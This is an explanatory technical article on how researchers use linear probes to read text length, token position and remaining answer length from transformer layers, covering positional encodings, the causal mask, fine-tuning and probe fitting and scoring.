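# Reading length and position from the layers of a transformer with linear probes, before and after fine-tuning

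## What does a layer-by-layer probe for length or position measure?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, represents a text as a row of vectors, one for each small piece of the text. It revises those vectors in a series of steps called layers. A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a logistic or linear regression, that researchers train on the vectors to find out whether they can predict some property of the text from them. The properties here are counts: how long the text is, where a given piece stands in it, or how much the model has left to write. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of scores from the first layer to the last, called the layer profile. Much of the interest is in the scores at the late layers and how they change when the model is trained further on a narrower task.

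Length is convenient to probe for because it is easy to count and the labels contain no errors. Forecasts of answer length also help servers that run language models schedule their work. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by AI safety as well. It uses the length of the answer still to come as a checkable proxy for something harder to test, whether a model has committed to a course of action before it starts to write.

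### From a sentence to hidden states

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It might cut "When does the ferry leave?" into six tokens: *When*, *does*, *the*, *ferry*, *leave* and the question mark. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table that it learned in training. The smaller BERT model, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, and each vector has 768 numbers. The table holds the same vector for *ferry* wherever the word appears, so a transformer also needs a way to convey order, called a positional encoding.

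The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, using parallel units called attention heads. Each head computes a "query" vector for the receiving token and a "key" vector for every token it may draw on (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The dot products of the query and keys are scaled and converted into weights that sum to one. For *ferry*, the weights might be 0.1 on *When*, 0.1 on *does*, 0.5 on *the* and 0.3 on *ferry* itself. The head multiplies each source token's vector by a learned matrix and adds up the results in those proportions. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

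Neither block overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(l) is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token after layer l. (The feed-forward block takes its input after the attention output has been added, and most models rescale the vector before each block.) The running sum for one token is its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. This matters for anything a probe might find. They also saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward units delete information by writing the negative of what is already present.

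### Encoders and decoders

In the original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the tokens that *ferry* can draw on depend on which half of the model is processing it. In the encoder, each token attends to the whole sequence. In the decoder, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The program enforces this restriction, called the causal mask, by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before it converts scores to weights, which gives those tokens a weight of zero. Most models since then have kept only one of the two halves.

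Encoders and decoders are usually trained on different tasks. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT, an encoder, mainly to predict masked words. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides, as in "When does the ___ leave?" A decoder learns to predict the next token. Given "When does the ferry", it has to assign a high probability to *leave*, which it computes from the hidden state of *ferry* after the last layer. The decoder's attention mask hides later tokens, because otherwise the model could read the answer one position to the right.

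Decoders now dominate text generation, but encoders remain common for classification and search. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) note in *Seq vs Seq* that BERT's base version had 90 million downloads in March 2025 alone. They also trained pairs of models, one encoder and one decoder, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair share data, architecture and recipe, and differ only in attention pattern and training objective. Most comparisons between encoders and decoders control for far less, so a difference between an encoder result from 2021 and a decoder result from 2026 may also reflect differences in data, architecture or recipe.

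### The probe

Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked with image classifiers, and they compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: the instrument has adjustable parts of its own, but it must not heat the thing it measures. So the network stays frozen. For a yes-or-no property, such as "this text has more than 50 tokens", the probe is

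p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same size, b is a single number, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w·h + b comes to 2, then p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b and nothing else. For a 12-layer model with 768-number hidden states that means 12 separate probes of 769 parameters each. When the target is a number, say the length itself, researchers drop the sigmoid and fit w·h + b directly.

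The standard choice for a decoder is to take h at the last token of the prompt. Ding and Zhang (2026) do this in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, using a logistic probe on frozen chat models for a property unrelated to length. A property counts as linearly readable at a layer if the probe predicts it on examples outside its training set. Showing that the score comes from the hidden states rather than from the probe or the data takes much more care.

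A linear probe measures how easily a linear model can extract a property, such as length or position, from a layer's output. A change in the probe's accuracy between layers therefore need not mean that the amount of information has changed. Alain and Bengio point out that a network never gains information about its input from one layer to the next, since each layer computes its output from the previous one. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured. They illustrate the difference between information and ease of use with a photograph of a lion and a dump of the file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but the picture is more useful to a person who has to react to the danger.

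In a transformer, the rule that information never grows from layer to layer applies to all of a layer's tokens together. A single token's hidden state can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. A probe's score at one token may therefore rise across layers because new information has reached that token or because information already there has become easier to read, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

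### How to score it

Three scores recur in this literature. The first, AUC, suits yes-or-no properties. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) explains it for medical tests as the probability that a randomly drawn sick person scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. For a probe that separates long texts from short ones, it is the probability that a randomly drawn long text scores higher than a randomly drawn short one. If two long texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two short ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the long text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends heavily on how far apart the classes are in length, since ranking texts of 1,000 tokens above texts of 10 is much easier than ranking texts of 11 tokens above texts of 10.

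R² and the mean absolute error measure how accurately a probe predicts a numerical target. R² is one minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always predicting the mean. For example, if three texts have 10, 20 and 30 tokens and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28, its squared errors sum to 8. Always predicting the mean of 20 gives a sum of 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true values, here (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 tokens.

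Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, prefer R² because it does not change with scale. Multiplying all those lengths and predictions by a hundred leaves R² at 0.96 but raises the mean absolute error to 133. However, R² also depends on how much the lengths vary. If the three texts had 19, 20 and 21 tokens and the probe missed by the same 2, 0 and 2, R² would be −3, worse than the constant guess. R² values from two papers are therefore not comparable when the spread of lengths differs.

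A mean absolute error, for its part, means little without the error of a constant guess beside it. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) supplies one: for token positions within a window of about 8,000, always guessing the same position misses by 2,016 tokens on average, so a probe that misses by 200 has removed nine tenths of the error. (The probes there are small two-layer networks, so their scores do not show what a linear probe would find.)

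### Position, input length and remaining length

"Length" in a paper's title can refer to several things. Suppose the model answers the ferry question with "At noon." That answer is four tokens long, counting the invisible marker that ends it.

| Latest token | Absolute position | Input length | Remaining length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| At | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| noon | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| . | 9 | 6 | 1 |
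| end marker | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Absolute position is a token's index from the start of the input. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tests for it with linear probes at each layer of several encoders and scores the probes by R². All 500 documents in that experiment were 512 tokens long, so even a perfect score would not show whether the models represent input length.

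Input length is the number of tokens in the text that the model receives. In a decoder, it is closely tied to position. The causal mask prevents *ferry* from attending to later tokens, so its hidden state is the same whether the text ends two tokens later or six hundred. An early token's hidden state can at best support a guess about the total length, based on the kind of text. The model has processed the whole input only at the last token, whose position equals the input length (first row of the table). A probe that recovers input length from a decoder's last token may therefore have found only that token's position, so the result is not evidence of a separate representation of length.

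In an encoder, every token attends to the whole text, and researchers usually pool the tokens by averaging their hidden states. Averaging can produce a length signal even if no individual token holds the length. If each hidden state encodes its token's position along some direction, the average along that direction for six tokens is (1+2+3+4+5+6)/6 = 3.5. For n tokens it is (n+1)/2, so a linear probe can recover n.

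Much of the encoder literature also measures length in words, not tokens. The probing benchmark in *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) includes a task that sorts sentences into six bins by word count. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) turned this task into a regression on BERT's averaged hidden states and rounded the output to a whole number. The rounded prediction was exactly right for 91% of sentences at the first layer and 44% at the last. Getting the exact word count 44% of the time is still a decent estimate, so the drop doesn't show that length information is gone by the last layer.

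Remaining length is the number of tokens the model still has to write, which Merzouk and colleagues define as T − t, where T is the length of the whole answer and t is the number of tokens written so far. The model can't find it just by counting the tokens it has already written. Remaining length is easy to confuse with position because, within a single answer, position rises by one whenever remaining length falls by one. In the table they always sum to 10. Showing that a probe measures remaining length rather than position therefore requires answers of many different lengths. *LARFT* (2026), which probes for the final length of a model's response, calls the two possible sources of a good score "planning" (how long the response will be) and "awareness" (how long it already is).

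### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower task or style. Devlin and colleagues start from BERT's pre-trained parameters, add one new output layer, and train all the parameters together on labelled examples. This takes at most an hour on a single cloud processor for any result in their paper. For a classification task, the new layer is a matrix of weights followed by a softmax, the many-class version of the sigmoid. This is almost the same formula as Alain and Bengio's probe, but training a probe leaves the hidden states unchanged, whereas fine-tuning also changes them to suit the task.

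The late layers are the natural place to look for changes from fine-tuning, since the training signal acts on the last layer directly and reaches the others only through it. Few tasks reward a model for keeping an exact count of its input, so fine-tuning could remove length information from these layers. A linear probe can test whether length is still recoverable there. If the probe succeeds, length is linearly decodable, but the fine-tuned model may not use it, because the residual stream carries earlier information forward until some layer cancels it. If the probe fails, fine-tuning may have erased the length, or the length may survive at other tokens or in a form that no linear probe can recover.

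## How does position get into the hidden states?

Position can enter a transformer's hidden states at the input, if the model adds a position vector to each token vector, or later, through attention. BERT and other older models add a position vector at the input. Most current decoders use RoPE, which doesn't, but position still enters their hidden states through attention, largely because of the causal mask. The route determines the first layer at which a probe can read position.

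### Vectors added at the input

The simplest device is a second lookup table, with a vector for every position. The model adds this vector to the token's own before the first layer:

h(0) = e + p(j)

In "When does the ferry leave?", *ferry* enters the first layer as e + p(4), where e is the token's vector and p(4) is the vector for position 4. If the word appeared again at position 40, it would enter as the same e plus p(40).

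BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI decoder, learn the entries of this table in training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, such a table is limited to the training length: if it stops at position 512, there is no vector for position 513. The original transformer computed its position vectors from a fixed formula instead, which Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, write as

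p(j) = [sin(ω₁j), cos(ω₁j), sin(ω₂j), cos(ω₂j), …], with ωᵢ = 1/10000^(2i/d)

where d is the size of the hidden state. The fast waves separate neighbouring tokens and the slow ones separate distant tokens, much as the last digit of a number changes at every step and the first digit rarely. With d = 768, pair 288 has ω = 0.001. Its sine entry is 0.004 at position 4 and 0.296 at position 300, so over this range it rises almost in proportion to position. A linear probe could use that entry directly, although the token's own vector adds noise to it.

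With either kind of vector, a probe can find position before the first layer runs. An encoder depends on this signal. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that without positional encoding, BERT would treat a text as a bag of words.

### RoPE and relative distance

RoPE, short for rotary positional encoding, works inside the attention heads. After a head has computed a token's query and key, it splits each of them into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair that turns by θ per token, the rotation at position m is the matrix R(m) with rows (cos mθ, −sin mθ) and (sin mθ, cos mθ). Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. Turning forward by nθ and back by mθ therefore amounts to one turn by (n−m)θ:

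R(m)ᵀR(n) = R(n−m)

The attention score is the dot product of the rotated query q at position m and the rotated key k at position n:

(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n−m)k

The two positions affect the dot product only through their difference. Suppose θ is 10 degrees and both q and k are (1, 0). The query of *ferry*, at position 4, turns by 40 degrees and the key of *the*, at position 3, by 30. Their dot product is cos 10° = 0.985. If a hundred other tokens came first, the angles would be 1,040 and 1,030 degrees and the dot product would still be 0.985. A real head has many such pairs of coordinates turning at different speeds, and the same is true of each pair.

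RoPE changes neither the token embeddings at the input nor the value vectors, which an attention head adds up and passes on. A probe trained on those embeddings can predict position only from patterns in language, such as which words tend to open a text.

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Short Data, Long Context*, tracked how positional differences develop in Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that alternates RoPE layers with layers that have no positional encoding. They fed it the same block of 2,048 tokens 64 times in a row and compared the copies. The input vectors and the unrotated queries were identical in every copy. The rotated queries differed, and the hidden states then drifted further apart with each layer. Huber and colleagues attribute the drift to RoPE, but the identity above means that rotation can't be the whole cause. If each copy attended only to itself, the distances between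 its tokens would be the same as in the first copy, and so would its attention scores, apart from rounding error. The most obvious explanation is that later copies have more text before them.

### How the causal mask brings absolute position back

To turn scores into weights, a head takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This is the softmax. If we count positions from 0, the causal mask lets token i attend to tokens 0 to i, so the sum has i+1 terms. Suppose that the scores depend purely on distance, as RoPE intends, and write f(i−j) for the score between tokens i and j. The weight is then

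a(i,j) = exp(f(i−j)) / [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))]

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with each token. In an encoder, the sum runs over the whole text, so it has the same number of terms for every token.

The simplest case is a head that gives all tokens the same score. At the nth token, counting from 1, each weight is 1/n, so the first token's weight is 0.0154 at n = 65 and 0.0111 at n = 90. The head's output is the average of the n value vectors, (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n, which includes v₁/n. If v₁ points partly in a direction that the other value vectors lack, the output along that direction is proportional to 1/n, and a linear probe with its weights along that direction can read it. The first token has to be distinctive because if all the value vectors had the same component in that direction, the average's component would be the same at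 every n.

Kazemnejad and colleagues use this construction to prove that a decoder without positional encoding can recover absolute position in its first layer. They set one entry of every token vector to 1, a second entry to 1 only for the marker that starts the text, and a third to 0. The keys depend only on the first entry, so they are all equal. The values copy the second entry, and the head writes their average, 1/n, into the third. A wide enough feed-forward block can then convert 1/n to n. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without positional encoding, the attention patterns most resembled those of T5, a Google model that adds a learned, distance-dependent number to each attention score.

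A yes-or-no probe and a regression probe can score very differently on the same signal, such as 1/n. Since 1/n always falls as n rises, a single cut at 0.013 separates texts of up to 76 tokens from longer ones without error, for an AUC of 1.0. A linear regression that predicts n from 1/n has an R² of about 0.99 over the narrow range from 65 to 90 tokens. Over all lengths from 1 to 512, equally represented, its R² is only about 0.09, because 1/n drops steeply at first and then flattens. A real hidden state has other directions that could help.

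The flattening also makes late positions hard to tell apart. Between n = 65 and n = 90 the weight changes by 0.0043, and between 1,065 and 1,090 by 0.00002, about 200 times less. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) likewise says that a model needs rapidly growing weights to separate neighbouring tokens by 1/n as the text gets longer. The paper therefore ranks this signal below added position vectors.

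In an encoder, the same equal-attention head would give the first token a weight of 1/T at every position, where T is the input length. The output would then encode the length of the text but not a token's position in it.

### How much the mask contributes in trained models

Kim, Liu and colleagues (*Behind RoPE*, 2025) looked for this effect in three RoPE decoders, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores over 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. If RoPE alone set the positional pattern, all pairs of tokens at the same distance should have the same average score. That held in the first layer, where scores are computed directly from the token vectors. In later layers, the averages also depended on where the pair stood in the text. These deviations were on a scale of about 1, while typical scores run to about 10. In a simulation with random inputs and no learned weights,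 the deviations disappeared when they removed the causal mask.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to measure how much of the effect is due to the mask. For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first has one free parameter for every distance i−j, so it captures any effect of relative position, whatever its shape. The second adds i and j as predictors. They used the rise in R² from the first to the second to measure leakage, the dependence on absolute position that a purely relative encoding should not have. Leakage was as large on random tokens as on natural text.

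They then removed the causal mask from the trained models, without retraining, and measured the leakage again. They attribute the leakage that disappeared to the mask, and the rest to position already present in the residual stream. The table gives leakage for the first five query positions (0 to 4) and, for comparison, for positions 25 to 49.

| Model | Positions 0–4, with mask | Positions 0–4, without mask | Share due to mask | Positions 25–49, with mask |
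|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.050 | 80% | 0.016 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.114 | 62% | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.313 | 0.161 | 49% | 0.017 |

Leakage is concentrated in roughly the first 25 tokens. It falls by a factor of about four after the first five positions and halves again after position 11. The softmax sum behaves similarly, since adding a fifth term changes it far more than adding a 201st. However, the mask accounts for less of the later leakage in some models than this suggests. Between positions 5 and 49, removing the mask made no clear difference in Llama and Mistral but still eliminated more than three quarters of the leakage in Qwen.

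I would be an overstatement to treat these percentages as precise.

 

The definition of leakage uses attention scores from before the softmax, and in the first layer those scores cannot depend on the mask. Yet Ruscio and colleagues report that removing the mask eliminates about half of Mistral's first-layer leakage. Their results for the whole model also conflict. In one analysis, 12% of Mistral's leakage remains on average without the mask, while in another, 50% to 90% remains in every layer. Kim and colleagues also found a mask effect using a different method, so its existence is better supported than its size.

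### The token at position 0

The 1/n example needs a distinctive first token, and many decoders have one. Llama and Mistral put the same start marker before every text. Under the causal mask this token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer is a fixed function of its input vector. Ruscio and colleagues found no variation in this hidden state across eight prompts, at any layer they measured in either model. Its norm is also about 14 times that of a typical hidden state in the middle of the text.

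Many heads give this token a large share of their attention, a pattern called an attention sink. The sink depends more on the marker than on its position, since a strong sink appeared at position 8 when Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker there. Qwen has no start marker, and its sink forms on whatever token comes first. In two heads of its layer 5, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction of the head's output. In Qwen, a positional signal anchored to the first token could therefore have a different direction from one text to the next, which would make it harder for a single linear probe to use.

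To test the marker's role, Ruscio and colleagues replaced its input vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token. Leakage at the first five positions fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068, and they could not trace the other 60%. They had already removed the causal mask, so position 0 could attend to the other tokens. The result therefore shows that the marker's vector matters, but it doesn't directly test the sealed-off path that the mask creates. Overwriting the hidden state at position 0 with an average from the middle of the same text reduced leakage by 22% when done at one layer, but raised it by 28% when done at every layer.

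Switching off RoPE's rotations doubled or tripled leakage in all three models. Ruscio and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden states already carry position, which the rotations partly obscure. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the single direction in the hidden states that best predicts position reduced leakage by only 3%. Disabling the 52 heads that attend most to the sink reduced it by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads. The signal seems to be spread over many directions and heads. Leakage is measured on attention scores rather than hidden states, so a probe could still find position after 25 tokens, even though leakage declines there.

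### Position in an untrained decoder

A decoder can produce a positional signal without a special first token, or even training. Haviv and colleagues found in 2022 that decoders trained without positional encoding still perform well, and Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, looked for the reason in the architecture. They took a 12-layer decoder with random weights and no positional encoding, fed it random vectors in place of words, and trained a probe on the frozen hidden states to predict each token's position in a sequence of 512. The probe's average error was lower than the 128 tokens expected from always guessing the middle, and it decreased with depth.

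Their explanation is about averaging. With small random weights all attention scores are close to zero, so each token attends almost equally to itself and everything before it. The output at position m is then an average of m unrelated vectors, and averages of more things vary less. The variance of each entry comes to

d²σ⁴/m

where σ is the standard deviation of the random weights. With their settings, d = 768 and σ = 0.02, that is 0.019 at position 5 and 0.00019 at position 500. The curve flattens as 1/n does, and Chi and colleagues use this to explain why later positions are harder to predict. In an encoder every token averages over the whole text, so m becomes the input length for all of them and the cue to position is gone.

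This result has little bearing on linear probes, though. The entries of the attention output average zero at every position and only their spread changes, so no weighted sum of them rises or falls with position. A non-linear step must first convert the change in spread into a change in average value. Chi and colleagues' probe included such a step because it was a two-layer network, and the feed-forward blocks in a transformer could do the same. The effect also weakens with training. In a model that Chi and colleagues trained without positional encoding, the lowest layer still followed the formula closely, but higher layers departed from it.

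Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different cue, the similarity between the attention outputs of neighbouring tokens. The output at *ferry* is an average over four tokens, and the output at *leave* is an average over the same four plus *leave* itself, so the two are similar. If the value vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, and each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions i and j is √(i/j) for i < j. That gives 0.89 for *ferry* and *leave*, 0.82 for *ferry* and the question mark, and 0.41 for *When* and the question mark.

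To measure this, Zuo and colleagues counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. In small models for four tasks on digits, such as addition and reversing a number, the rate for the input vectors was close to chance (0.5). After a single causal attention layer, it was between 0.80 and 0.99, with or without training. A model without the causal mask showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues later proved that the pattern must occur in a simplified decoder with no learned weights, where attention scores in the second layer rise steadily as the earlier token gets closer.

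In the trained models, variance was a less reliable guide to order than similarity. But similarity compares two hidden states, and a linear probe takes only one at a time as input. The non-linear probes that Zuo and colleagues trained on single hidden states of untrained models did worst of all. This seems to contradict Chi and colleagues, but the test was harder because the probes were trained on texts made of the digits 5 to 9 and tested on the digits 0 to 4. Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither cue fully accounts for how well these models handle order.

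### Later layers can rebuild position

Added position vectors enter once, whereas RoPE acts in every attention layer that uses it. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences of this difference in image classifiers and other image encoders that cut a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and treat the patches as tokens. The models have no causal mask. Four use added position vectors, and four use RoPE with separate rotations for rows and columns. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches' content before measuring so that the picture would not reveal where a patch belongs.

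Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six of the RoPE models' twelve layers and restored them in the last six. They measured how closely the similarity of two hidden states followed the distance between their patches on the grid, on a scale where 0 means no positional signal and 1 is the intact model. By the input to the last layer, the four models had recovered to between 0.50 and 0.71. Linear probes showed a smaller recovery. When the team switched off only the row or only the column rotations in the first six layers, probes for the missing coordinate regained 0.21 to 0.47 of their normal accuracy above the floor.

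In the models with added vectors, Mannes and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into separate features, to find about 20 features per model that respond to particular rows or columns. When they deleted these features at the third layer, the accuracy of a linear probe for exact position fell from nearly 100% to between 4% and 28%, and it regained no more than 1.5 points in later layers. This drop overstates how much position information the features hold, because the autoencoder reconstructs the hidden states imperfectly. When the part missing from the reconstruction was added back, the probe at that layer scored 57% to 93%.

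Relative rotations alone do not give a patch's absolute position, and these models have no causal mask to supply it. They get it from the edge of the image. At the fifth layer, row and column probes were right for 95% to 100% of patches on the border but only 14% to 56% in the centre. A patch on the border has no neighbours beyond the edge, which attention can detect. A RoPE text encoder might use the start and end of a text in the same way, though Mannes and colleagues studied only images. A decoder also has the causal mask in every layer, so its later layers may be able to rebuild position too.

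## How is a length probe trained and checked?

Researchers train a length probe by running ordinary logistic regression on saved hidden states. Interpreting the score is harder, because a high score can come from the topics of the texts, an error in the code, or a probe with more free parameters than examples. Researchers have a control for each of these.

### Choosing the label, the token and the layer

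The simplest label is long or short, and AUC measures how well the probe separates the two. A separate class for each position works for short lists, and regression on the token count handles a continuous range.

The next choice is which token's vector to use. For a decoder, it is usually the last token's, but chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template, so every prompt ends in the same token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that this token carries only the information about the message that attention has moved into it. The paper's probes, which separate short-term from long-term choices, reached about 93% accuracy at the fixed token and 99.2% at the last token of the user's text. For length, the fixed token has the advantage that its identity can't reveal the length. The identity of the text's last token could, for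 example if most long texts ended in a full stop and most short ones in a question mark.

The alternative is to pool all the tokens' hidden states into one vector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, test an average, a softmax-weighted average and the maximum of each entry, alongside the last token alone. Pooling can create a length signal that no single hidden state contains. Maximum pooling does this because the largest of n random numbers tends to grow with n. For draws from a standard normal distribution, it averages 1.54 with 10 draws and 2.51 with 100.

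An average has a similar problem if it includes the start marker, whose hidden state in Llama and Mistral is about 14 times the typical size. The marker contributes 1.4 times the typical size to an average over 10 tokens, but only 0.14 times to an average over 100. Leaving it out removes this cue to length. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which describes a detector for answers that their source text doesn't support, averages only the answer's tokens.

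Layer numbers also need care, because the vector that enters one layer is the same as the vector that leaves the layer before it. Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for this work, returns one more set of hidden states than the model has layers, because entry 0 holds the input vectors. Entry 1 holds the output of the first layer. For Llama and Qwen models, the last entry has also passed through the final normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size. If part of the length signal lies in the size of the vector, the normalisation removes it, and the layer profile may drop at its last point even if the last layer preserved the signal. Probing that layer's output before the normalisation avoids the problem.

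### Fitting the probe

The researcher splits the texts into a training set and a held-out set, then standardises the hidden states by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a few entries with very large variance can dominate the probe. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compute both statistics on the training set and apply them unchanged to the rest, so that nothing about the held-out examples leaks into training. Their probes then minimise the standard loss for L2-regularised logistic regression:

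J = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

For a length probe, N is the number of training texts, yᵢ is 1 for a long text and 0 for a short one, and pᵢ is the probability of "long" that the probe assigns to text i. A long text with p = 0.88 adds 0.13 to the sum, and one with p = 0.12 adds 2.12. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the squared size of the weights. Without it, the weights would grow without limit if a probe separated the training texts perfectly, because doubling w and b would always lower the first term.

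Many programs set the penalty through C = 1/(αN), usually with C = 1 as the default. α is then 1/160 for 160 training texts and 1/20,000 for 20,000. The default therefore penalises the weights 125 times less, relative to the average loss, in the larger study.

Mehrafarin and Konstas choose α by nested cross-validation. They divide the questions into five groups, or folds, and set one aside. For each of eight values of α, they train the probe on three of the other four folds and score it on the fourth, in every combination. They refit the probe on all four folds with the best value and only then score it on the fold they set aside. All hidden states from one question stay in the same fold, because states from the same text resemble each other. For the same reason, a length study that uses long and short versions of an article should keep both in one fold.

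### A published recipe

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, give the full settings for a probe of position. They compare three decoders, each with 665 million parameters and 30 layers. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the second, half the layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows and no positional encoding in its full-attention layers.

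Each prompt lists 20 objects in boxes, in sentences such as "the hat is in Box B". Enouen and Galhotra take the 1,280-number residual stream that enters block 15 at each box letter and train a probe to predict the object's place in the list, from 1 to 20. They standardise the vectors and fit a multiclass logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C = 1. They train on 20,000 examples from 1,000 prompts and test on another 1,000 prompts. They repeat the procedure eight times with new prompts. As a control, they train a second probe on the same vectors to predict which of 82 objects is in the box. Objects appear in random places in the list, so the control label is independent of position.

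| Model | Place in list (guessing: 5%) | Object (guessing: about 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| RoPE, half the layers windowed | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Same windows, RoPE only in windowed layers | 82.7% | 99.4% |

These models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and versions with further training at 32,000 gave the same order. Accuracies varied by 0.3 points or less across the eight repeats, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the 12-point drop. A generally poor hidden state or a badly fitted probe doesn't explain it either, because both should also have lowered the score for objects. But that score is so close to 100% that it could hide a modest loss. Every item follows the same sentence pattern, so the probe may be using the item's token position rather than its place in the list.

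### What 200 texts can show

Most studies have far fewer than 20,000 examples. Suppose a researcher has 100 long and 100 short texts, and each hidden state h has 2,500 numbers, so the probe has 2,501 parameters. The probe separates the classes if w·h + b equals 1 for every long text and −1 for every short one. This gives 200 equations with 2,501 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels, even random ones, unless the vectors line up in some special way. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the hidden states encode length.

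Researchers sometimes reduce the hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps only the k directions along which they vary most. *Grounding Probes* notes that this leaves the probe with k + 1 free parameters. The reduction must be drastic for training accuracy to be informative, because with 99 directions a linear probe can still separate about half of all possible labellings of 200 points.

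Held-out AUC is informative, but it has sampling error. The Hanley–McNeil formula, which is common in medicine, estimates its standard error (SE). *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, uses the formula to check whether 193 patients are enough:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

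Here A is the AUC, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Q₁ estimates the chance that two random long texts both score above a random short one, and Q₂ estimates the chance that a random long text scores above two random short ones. For A = 0.90 and 100 texts in each class, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and the numerator is 5.12. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023.

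| Held-out texts | AUC | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long, 100 short | 0.90 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 20 long, 20 short | 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 100 long, 100 short | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Five-fold cross-validation scores all 200 texts as held-out examples, so the first row applies. A single split that uses 80% of the texts for training leaves only 40 for testing, so the second row applies. The third row shows that a layer with an AUC of 0.56 may carry no signal. The formula needs only the AUC and the two counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses all the individual scores, and reports close agreement across forty data sets. The formula assumes the examples are independent, so 100 long texts cut from ten articles count as fewer than 100 independent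 examples.

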